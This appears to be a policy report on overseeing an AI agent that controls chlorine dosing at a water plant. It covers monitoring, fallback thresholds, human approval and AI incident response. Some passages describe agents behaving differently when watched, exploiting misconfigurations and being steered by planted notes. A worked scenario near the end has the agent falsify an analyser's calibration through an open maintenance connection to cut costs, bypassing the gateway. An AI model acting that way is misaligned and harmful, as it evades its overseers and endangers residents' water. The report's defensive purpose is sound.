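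The utility can also store the agent's explanations, but it should label them as the agent's claims rather than as facts about the plant. Monitoring a model's stated reasoning is useful but not sufficient, because the method has shown only "promising early signs", a phrase that *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes from other researchers.

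### What to watch

Rao and colleagues wrote NIST AI 800-4 after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which the utility could apply as follows.

| Category | Question | What the utility could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Chlorine at the edge of town, and the agent's answers to a fixed set of past situations |
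| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Delays, missing readings, and periods when the agent is silent |
| Human factors | Can people understand the system, and are its outputs good? | Whether the control-room screen shows what changed and why |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Unexpected connections, and use of the agent's credential from another computer |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | Time outside the required range, and missed water samples |
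| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Illness or complaints across the town, and reports from other utilities with the same agent |

The categories make a good checklist, and the last covers the risk that one faulty update could affect many towns on the same night. But the report is mainly useful as a list of what practitioners cannot yet do well. It describes a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and tools, and owners have to set their own baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review. The list is based on what people said in workshops and papers, mostly about generative AI in general, so it does not measure how common each problem is in plants.

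Several of the gaps affect the utility directly. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring lacks reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and that such answers are often late or expensive. At the utility, nobody knows the ideal set-point for a given night, and the best available evidence, the reading at the edge of town, arrives six hours later. Logs are often scattered across systems, and the utility's would be on the gateway, the PLC and the supplier's servers. Identifiers for agents are not yet standardised. Rao and colleagues also warn that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

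Drift is the gap that needs the most regular attention, and either the river or the agent can cause it. If the river changes, more readings will fall outside the conditions the utility tested, and a computer can count them. If the agent changes, perhaps because the supplier has altered the model without notice, it will answer the same question differently. The utility could give it the same 50 recorded situations every Sunday and compare its set-points with those from the week it was approved. The agent might recognise a recording, so staff should also compare the live choices it makes in similar weather.

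A rise in the number of proposals the gateway refuses is another early sign. If the gateway normally refuses two a day and refusals are independent, a day with eight or more would occur by chance only about once in two and a half years, so eight would be a reasonable alarm level. But refusals tend to cluster during storms, so the utility should use its own records to set separate levels for clear and cloudy days. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-4, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. For this plant, the gateway can check every change, and a weekly replay is enough to detect most unannounced updates before they have run for long.

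### When to revert to non-AI control

CISA and its partners tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The plant should fall back to traditional automation or manual control. The agencies give no numbers, so the utility has to choose them. An illustrative set might be:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
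|---|---|---|
| Silence from the agent | 15 minutes | Backup dose |
| River conditions | Outside the tested range | Backup dose |
| The two outlet analysers | Differ by more than 0.2 mg/L | Pump speed follows the water flow, without using either analyser |
| Record store | Stops receiving entries | Backup dose |
| Refusals by the gateway | Eight in a day | Backup dose, agent gives advice only |
| Weekly replay | Set-points differ by more than 0.1 mg/L on average | Backup dose, agent gives advice only |
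| Chlorine at the edge of town | Below 0.7 mg/L | Backup dose, agent gives advice only |

The backup dose is 1.2 mg/L when the river is clear and 1.5 mg/L when it is cloudy or the turbidity sensor gives no reading. The operator can choose another dose. A different response is needed when the chlorine analysers disagree, because the PLC uses a chlorine reading to control the pump. If that reading is wrong, the pump can give the wrong dose even with a fixed set-point.

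The gateway should make these switches automatically, without relying on the agent's assessment of whether it is fit to continue. A person should decide when the agent gets control back. The designers of Auto GCAS similarly required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. If a system that supports Auto GCAS fails, Auto GCAS does not intervene and the pilot keeps flying. Nobody is at the utility's controls at four in the morning, so if the gateway's own checks fail, the PLC must switch to the backup dose by itself.

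CISA and its partners also want owners to add the new ways an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. The utility should rehearse each row of the table on the real PLC, because an untested threshold might stop the pump instead of changing its dose.

### Why most alarms are false

Fixed rules detect only what engineers anticipated, so the utility might add a monitor, perhaps another AI model, that looks for unusual commands. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's commands is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At 200 commands a day, the agent issues 10,000 in 50 days. The monitor will probably catch the one harmful command, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, or two a day.

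The chance that any one alarm is genuine is therefore:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Harmless commands vastly outnumber harmful ones, so more than 99 in 100 alarms from a monitor that sounds excellent are false. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. The monitor also misses one in 20 harmful commands, or about one every 1,000 days.

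False alarms are a problem even when nothing else goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers measured how late pilots would pull up on their own, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. The utility can do a good deal to reduce the number of alarms its operators have to respond to.

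| Version of the monitor | False alarms in 50 days | Chance of catching the harmful command | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Less sensitive: flags 0.1% of harmless commands and 80% of harmful ones | 10 | 80% | 7% |
| Original, with a second check that confirms 2% of false alarms and 90% of genuine ones | 2 | 86% | 30% |
| Original, applied only to the 500 commands that take the set-point below 1.0 mg/L | 5 | 95% | 16% |

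Making the monitor less sensitive is the simplest change, but it would then miss more of the commands it should catch. Adding a second check gives much better calculated results, but the calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. That would not be true if both used the same river sensor or the same model, so a laboratory sample or a second sensor upstream would be a better second check than another AI model reading the same data.

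Checking only the riskiest commands raises the share of checked commands that are harmful. The figures in the last row assume that every harmful command is a cut below 1.0 mg/L, so the utility would still need the filter for overdoses and the alarm for long periods at a high dose. The utility could also treat a run of alarms on the same night as a single event, since an agent that misjudges a storm may be wrong many times in a row.

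The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts, where the doors should almost never fail to detect a person and an unnecessary reopening hardly matters. A cut in the chlorine dose is more like the lift. After an alarm, the gateway could delay the cut for half an hour while it takes more readings, and call the operator only if they confirm the alarm. With the monitor applied only to cuts below 1.0 mg/L, five false alarms in 50 days would leave the chlorine slightly higher than the town needed for two and a half hours in total.

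## When does human oversight work?

Many of the alarms and fallbacks considered so far depend on a person to make a decision. That person needs enough time, the right information, the skill to judge and the authority to refuse. Accident investigations and experiments suggest that people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. A utility therefore gains more by asking its operator to review the ten riskiest changes each day than all 200, and it should test whether the operator catches the bad ones.

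### Four kinds of oversight

A human in the loop approves each of the agent's actions, and a human on the loop watches the agent and can intervene. Other people oversee the agent by setting its limits before it starts or reviewing its record afterwards.

| Role at the water utility | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Minutes, before every change | The proposal, the agent's reasons and independent readings | Working out a suitable dose without the agent | To refuse or amend a request |
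| Supervising and intervening | Enough to notice a problem and act before it does harm | Live readings, and alarms that come early | Recognising trouble and running the plant by hand | To take over at once, without asking a manager |
| Setting limits in advance | Days or weeks | The hazard analysis, test results and the river's history | Process engineering | To restrict the agent and reject a supplier's update |
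| Reviewing afterwards | A few hours a week | Complete records that the agent cannot alter | Investigation, and knowledge of the plant | To tighten limits or suspend the agent |

Approval is the most demanding role for the person on shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Current interfaces do not help the approver remember and attend to all of this.

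Supervision depends on a warning that arrives before the harm. On the night of the storm, an operator watching the outlet analyser would see chlorine settle at 0.6 mg/L, the level the agent had set. The reading that showed a problem would come six hours later, from the edge of town. A limit set in advance would work without anyone watching, but only if an engineer had thought of storms. A review afterwards would be too late for the people who had already drunk the water, though it might lead to a better limit.

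### Approving all 200 changes

Spending two minutes on each of the 200 requests would take 400 minutes a day, or 28% of every shift. If the operator spent an hour on a broken pump, about eight requests would be left waiting, most of them based on old readings. If each review took slightly more than seven minutes, a single operator could not keep up even by doing nothing else.

Almost all of this work would be unnecessary. If 1 in 10,000 commands is harmful, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation, the operator would spend about 333 hours reviewing requests for each harmful one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. People get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny.

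Asking a human to review more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome. These numbers are illustrative and don't show how many requests a plant operator can handle, but the comparison supports treating the operator's attention as a limited resource.

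Attackers may also try to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks. The utility's approval screen should therefore show the agent's own account alongside readings taken directly from the sensors.

### Setting a threshold for approval

Some AI companies already sort actions by their consequences. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, requires the user to confirm actions with real-world effects and to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines high-risk operations.

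The utility could sort the water agent's changes by how much harm a mistake would do, how soon the harm would begin, and whether staff could reverse the change in time. The gateway's storm minimum of 1.0 mg/L is a natural threshold, because it already allows for the chlorine that water loses in the pipes after a storm.

| Proposed change | Harm if the agent is wrong | Can staff reverse it in time? | Who decides? |
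|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the set-point, up to 2.0 mg/L | Wasted chlorine, and harmful by-products over several days | Yes | The agent, with an alarm after 12 hours above 1.8 mg/L |
| Cut it to 1.0 mg/L or higher | Little, even after a storm | Yes | The agent, with a weekly review |
| Cut it below 1.0 mg/L when the river appears clear | Too little chlorine in homes within six hours, if the river sensor is wrong | No, because nobody can recall water that has left the plant | The operator |
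| Cut it below 1.0 mg/L when the river is cloudy | Too little chlorine in homes within six hours | No | The gateway, which refuses |

In the alarm calculation, 500 of every 10,000 commands took the set-point below 1.0 mg/L, or ten a day. If the operator spent ten minutes on each, they would need 100 minutes a day, a quarter of the time needed to approve every command. Ten minutes is enough to check a second sensor or telephone someone who can see the river.

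The utility must also decide what happens if nobody answers. A cut below 1.0 mg/L should not go ahead without an answer, because waiting uses only a little extra chlorine. Holding back an increase during a storm would be dangerous, so increases should not need approval.

The threshold for human approval should apply to the resulting dose, not the size of the step. The gateway limits each cut to 0.1 mg/L, so a rule that required approval only for larger cuts would never apply. Even a good threshold depends on the engineer understanding the consequences, since a dangerous change placed in the wrong row would go ahead without approval. Where harm can follow within seconds, a person may not have enough time to decide, so the equipment must be able to protect people by itself.

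### Watching a system that rarely fails

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while a trained operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over.

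The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

While the car was moving on public roads that night, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance.

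The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Its review of earlier research found the same problem in air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that better automation makes them more likely to miss a failure.

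Uber had also made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators in each car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, although its occasional checks had caught 18 people breaking its phone rules in less than a year. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that, when the operator looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

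A similar chime would be of little use at the water plant, where the single operator has other equipment to look after. The utility should assume that nobody is watching the chlorine screen at any given moment, and rely on alarms and automatic limits that work without someone watching.

### Assuming a prompt response

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On each flight, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had expected pilots to respond.

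Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, act immediately to counter it, and follow a memorised procedure. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator that reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The pilots therefore did not face the warnings that the fault triggered on the real flights, including a shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

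The NTSB used preliminary accident data to compare the two accident flights with an earlier flight that had the same fault. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the earlier flight eventually switched off the automatic movement and landed safely. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that the accident crews had faced multiple simultaneous alarms and alerts.

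Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would respond in time also led to weaker safety requirements for the equipment. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined which requirements the equipment had to meet.

The utility could make the same mistake by writing in its safety case that "the operator will raise the dose within ten minutes". A test with one alarm on a quiet afternoon would not support that claim. A fair test would include the alarms that a storm sets off together, such as river cloudiness, a blocked filter and a failed pump, along with phone calls from residents.

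### Checking an agent's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can affect people who are paying attention. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal.

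Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. After seeing the results for their first solutions, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts across both rounds (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at four or five out of five. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions, but knowing this was not enough to prevent overconfidence.

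Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent on the repair. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that two minutes is enough to find a plausible error.

Seeing an obvious failure helped participants fix hidden defects only briefly, if at all. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and success varied greatly between tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

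Better displays may not make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had a large effect when they used the usual record of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

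Neither set of experiments involved plant operators, whose professional training and knowledge of their equipment might help them catch more errors. But two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a hidden or obvious defect, while the water operator would see only one bad request in 500 if all the harmful commands in the alarm calculation are cuts below 1.0 mg/L. The NTSB's account of complacency suggests that such rare errors would be harder to catch.

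### Losing the skill to take over

Automation leaves people to supervise routine work but takes away the experience they need to intervene when it fails. Dissanayake and colleagues discuss this problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called one of the "ironies of automation". CISA and its partner agencies warn that plant staff may lose manual skills in this way and may also misread an AI system's output, but they do not estimate how quickly the skills are lost.

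In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and they rated their own ability. If the pattern holds at the utility, an operator who knows how the river affects chlorine will be a better overseer than one who mainly knows how to use the agent.

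Regular practice is the obvious remedy. The utility could switch the agent off for two of its 21 weekly shifts. Each of the six operators would then set the dose by hand once every three weeks. Most of those shifts would be in ordinary weather, so the operators would also need to practise handling storms in a simulator. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as additional sensors and their own senses. At a water plant, this could mean looking at the river and testing a sample by hand.

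### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A later section covers which systems count as high-risk and when these duties begin.

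The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not require approval of every action or set a detection rate or response time. It calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the programming experiment suggests that awareness alone may do little. A stop button for the water agent would meet the article's purpose only if pressing it left the pump running on the backup dose.

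For plants where an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting these through the plant's existing process for managing changes. They warn that problems can escalate unnoticed when AI controls equipment directly. Where AI is changing the control logic, they advise adding points at which a person must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger the intervention.

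At the utility, a disagreement between the two river sensors could be such a point. The gateway would hold the set-point at 1.0 mg/L or above until the operator found out which sensor was right. This follows the agencies' advice without relying on the operator to spot the problem first.

### A safeguard or someone to blame?

Human approval worked during AISI's hacking tests, when a software maintainer with the time, knowledge and authority to say no refused an agent's malicious code. CISA and its partners say that operators bring context to decisions and that taking part in them keeps operators trained for emergencies. Approval also makes a person answerable for a decision, which matters to a town because it cannot hold software responsible.

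Sceptics reply that an owner can add a person to the process without giving that person a realistic chance to prevent harm. The Tempe crash is a strong example. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator was at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

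The sceptics are right to warn that a person's presence can become a reason to leave out other protection. Uber relied on an operator while removing a layer of automatic braking, and Boeing rated the hazard lower because of its assumption about pilots. At the utility, a manager might likewise decide that the gateway does not need a storm minimum because the operator approves every cut.

Human approval can be a safeguard for a few slow, important decisions if someone has checked that it works. If an operator had to rush through 200 requests a day, the main effect of approval would be to record that the operator had approved the agent's mistakes. Much of the responsibility for a missed error should then fall on whoever set the workload.

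### What an auditor could measure

An auditor could not determine from procedures and training certificates whether the utility's operators catch bad requests. Uber, for example, had a phone policy, a training programme and cameras. An auditor should therefore look at what operators do, starting with drills in which the utility mixes deliberately bad requests with real ones.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
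|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Insert bad requests at unannounced times, and have the gateway block them even if the operator approves | Operators may be more alert just after a drill |
| Time to intervene | Time the whole response in a simulated fault, from the first sign to a corrected dose | A test with only one alarm may be too easy |
| Share of requests refused | Count refusals, separately for real and test requests | A low share may mean a good agent or a careless operator |
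| Time spent on each request | Use the approval screen's logs | An open screen does not prove that anyone is reading it |
| Manual practice | Record when each operator last ran the dosing by hand | Calm-weather shifts are poor practice for storms |

An operator's refusal rate means little by itself. An operator who approves all 300 real requests in a month may have been right every time. If the same operator approves most of the bad test requests, the auditor has evidence of rubber-stamping. The test requests should include some that are unusual but correct, because an operator who refused everything would catch every bad one and make the agent useless.

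Operators' own confidence is a poor substitute for these measures, as the programming experiment showed. Setting targets for the measures can also distort them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised it as a major challenge for monitoring. If the utility required operators to refuse 5% of requests, they could meet the target by refusing harmless ones.

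The auditor also needs enough drills to draw a conclusion. An operator crew that catches 15 of 20 bad requests has an observed detection rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Even at 75%, the crew misses one bad request in four, while protection at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, may fail no more than one time in ten. By the 3/*n* rule, the utility would need about 30 drills without a miss to show that the crew meets that limit. At four drills a month, that would take seven to eight months.

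## What should happen after an agent acts outside its task?

Even a well-trained operator will sometimes approve a bad request, and an agent may find a way to act without approval. In either case, the utility should first put the process under conventional control and preserve the evidence, because finding out whether an attacker or the agent itself was responsible may take days. Existing guidance on cyber incidents mostly assumes an attacker, and US agencies wrote their first guidance on agents that act without instructions mainly for the companies that train and test them.

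### How responders handle a cyber incident

The usual US guide to incident response is NIST's SP 800-61. Its 2012 edition divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review afterwards. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework instead. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation. Detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself, and the lessons feed back into all six functions.

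Suppose an intruder logs in to the water agent's server with a stolen password. Staff notice the unfamiliar login, block the account, remove whatever the intruder installed, restore the server from a clean copy and change the passwords. These steps work because the problem came from outside and the system was sound before the intrusion.

They help much less when the agent is the source of the harm. The agent uses a legitimate account, so there is no unfamiliar login to detect. There may also be no malicious code to remove. A clean copy of the agent has the same model and instructions, so it may do the same thing in the next storm.

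The US legal definition of an incident causes a similar difficulty, because it covers only events that jeopardise information or a system without lawful authority, or that break the law or a security policy. The agent's choice of 0.6 mg/L on the night of the storm probably met neither condition, because the utility had authorised it to choose the set-point.

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists three roles for AI in such incidents: victim or target, deceiver, and "force-multiplier" for an attacker or defender. An authorised agent that causes harm when nobody is attacking fits none of these roles. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses a broader scheme that counts unauthorised decisions and data drift as unintentional AI incidents.

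Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that frameworks such as SP 800-61 deal poorly with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than they need to, which at a water plant could include the dosing pump.

### What the Key Practices ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA addressed part of this problem in their Key Practices, which NSA lists under the date 16 October 2026. The National Law Review gives the document's two main definitions. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably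 foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers. The agencies also give examples outside computing, including unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. If an agent found its own way to run a dosing pump, that would clearly be a control incident.

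The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices "may also apply to deployers", such as the utility, and the last column below adapts them to the water plant.

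| Stage | Key practices | What the utility could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls on agents. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | Restrict the agent's permissions, and rehearse running the plant without it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and keep them secure | Set alarms that the agent cannot alter, and regularly try to fool them |
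| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down unwanted activity | Keep refused proposals as well as accepted ones, and suspend the agent without stopping the pump |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Show on real equipment that the new safeguards would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information with the public | Call health officials and the supplier, and publish an account |

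The agencies tell operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A plant owner should expect the agent to find any maintenance connection that someone forgets to close. The agencies also want operators to test their controls with people and AI systems, but to use AI only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. For example, the utility could let an AI system attack a simulated plant, but not the live one.

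The definitions still leave out an important case.

| Event at the water utility | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen password lowers the set-point | Yes | No |
| An attacker's planted note makes the agent lower it | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| The agent finds an open connection and alters a chlorine analyser | Possibly | Yes |
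| The agent chooses 0.6 mg/L after the storm, within its limits | Probably not | Probably not |

On the night of the storm, the agent stayed within its task but did it badly. A utility that copied only these definitions into its procedures would have no reason to respond. The utility should add a trigger based on results, such as any reading below 0.5 mg/L at the edge of town, whatever the cause.

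### Did anyone instruct the agent?

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model therefore count as instructed.

This distinction matters because the two causes need different remedies. If a planted note caused the action, the utility should find out who wrote it and restrict who can write such notes. If the agent acted on its own, the utility has to retest or replace it. Researchers who want to know how often agents exceed their task unprompted also need figures that exclude attacks.

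After an agent acts outside its task, responders may not know the cause for some time. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which argues that an agent's intent is often unknown when the incident occurs. Investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is right that the agent's intent is often unknown at first.

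Plant engineers already have trouble telling attacks from malfunctions in ordinary equipment. Sophisticated attackers often make an attack look like a malfunction, according to Control Global's *ISA MLM-38A ‘Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents’ has been issued*. Industrial Cyber's *ISA’s MLM 38A document focuses on control system cyber incidents* gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges by changing the pressure readings in their controllers while the control room saw different readings. Nobody recognised the damage as cyber-related at first, so the cyber response started late.

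The utility can avoid a similar delay by using the same procedure for the first few hours of every incident involving the agent. Staff would record the cause as unknown and change the entry when they have evidence.

### Developers and the people their agents affect

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the agencies wrote for AI developers and neglected the organisations harmed by the developers' agents. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

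The Key Practices partly answer this criticism. The agencies tell developers to notify any party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if it was not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. TechRadar objects that developers have to revoke only the credentials they control, but a developer usually cannot cancel a password that another company issued.

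TechRadar's argument about monitoring is stronger. The agencies list four layers to watch: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They leave out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act in other people's systems. An affected company's own logs of those accounts may be its best evidence, because the agent did not write them.

Those logs may also be gone by the time a warning arrives, because many organisations keep them for only 90 days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one that affected three companies.

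The advice on notifying affected parties also does not clearly include residents who drink poorly disinfected water from a water plant, because they have no compromised computer system. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that future phases of NIST's work may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, but this would still not cover a utility's duties to its customers.

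### What NIST's workshop found

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, one speaker was from Amazon Web Services, and wrote in an abstract that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans (NIST, 2026). According to MeriTalk, NIST's summary of the workshop, IR 8621, states that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

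ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the main gaps:

- **Telemetry**, the data that systems send to their monitors. Ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour.
- **Forensics.** An AI system may respond differently to similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did.
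- **Containment.** An agent can use several tools and services, so isolating one computer may not stop it.
- **Vendor duties.** Model suppliers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the records that investigators need. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence.

MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The water agent's readings contain nothing private, but its shift notes might mention a worker's illness.

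NIST may split its update of the incident guidance in SP 800-61 into two parts. The agent's decision during the storm would belong in the second part, on misuse and malfunction, because NIST gave operational failures in critical infrastructure as an example of malfunction in its slides for the workshop. NIST has not committed to that part and has set no deadline for either.

### A water-plant incident, from alarm to restart

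Suppose a technician services one of the two chlorine analysers at the plant's outlet and leaves its maintenance connection open to the agent's part of the network. It is a stormy night, and the set-point is at the gateway's minimum of 1.0 mg/L. At 22:00 the agent, which is meant to keep costs down, uses the connection to make the analyser read 0.15 mg/L too high. The PLC relies on that analyser, so it cuts the dose until the reading is 1.0 again and the true level is 0.85. At 02:00 the agent adds another 0.15 mg/L to the error. The gateway does not detect either change because the agent's connection to the analyser bypasses it.

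The first alarm comes at 02:01, when the analysers differ by 0.3 mg/L, more than the permitted 0.2. The pump automatically stops using the analysers and doses in proportion to the water flow, at a rate that gives about 1.5 mg/L. A hand test agrees with the second analyser, so the first is wrong, but the operator does not know whether the cause is a dirty sensor, an intruder or the agent. The operator suspends the agent's credential anyway, which is safe because the pump no longer depends on the agent.

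Suspending the agent would not have been enough, because the false calibration would have stayed in the analyser and the PLC would have brought the true level down to 0.7 mg/L. Water loses about 0.4 mg/L on its way to the edge of town after a storm, so homes there would have received 0.3 mg/L. Switching off everything the agent might have touched, including the PLC, would have stopped the pump. The plant needs conventional control that uses a suitable dose and does not rely on any measurement the agent could have altered. NIST (2026) similarly advises manufacturers in a draft guide that layered defences cannot remove every cyber risk, so they also need a plan to restore operations.

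Staff should also pause the utility's pump-scheduling agent if it uses the same model, as the Key Practices advise for similar agents. While that agent is paused, the pumps need a fixed schedule.

**The next two hours.** An on-call engineer examines the records and finds that the analysers' readings began to diverge at 22:00. For four hours, water left the plant with 0.85 mg/L. It will reach the edge of town between about 04:00 and 08:00 with about 0.45 mg/L, below the required 0.5. At 02:30 the engineer calls the health authority, which has an hour and a half to decide whether to warn residents before the first of this water arrives. Staff may be able to flush some of it out of the pipes.

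**Preserving evidence.** Staff should copy the analyser's settings before recalibrating it to fix the problem, because recalibration could erase the clearest evidence of what happened.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser's settings and change log | The utility | Someone recalibrates it |
| Network records of the maintenance connection | The utility | The equipment overwrites old entries |
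| Shift notes and readings that the agent received | The utility | Someone tidies up the logbook |
| The agent's reasoning, tool use and exact model version | The supplier | The supplier deletes the records or updates the model |
| Chlorine levels at the edge of town | The utility | Nobody takes samples before 08:00 |

The Key Practices also call for keeping model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, as far as an investigation needs them. Only the supplier can keep them, and the utility can insist on this only if the contract requires it.

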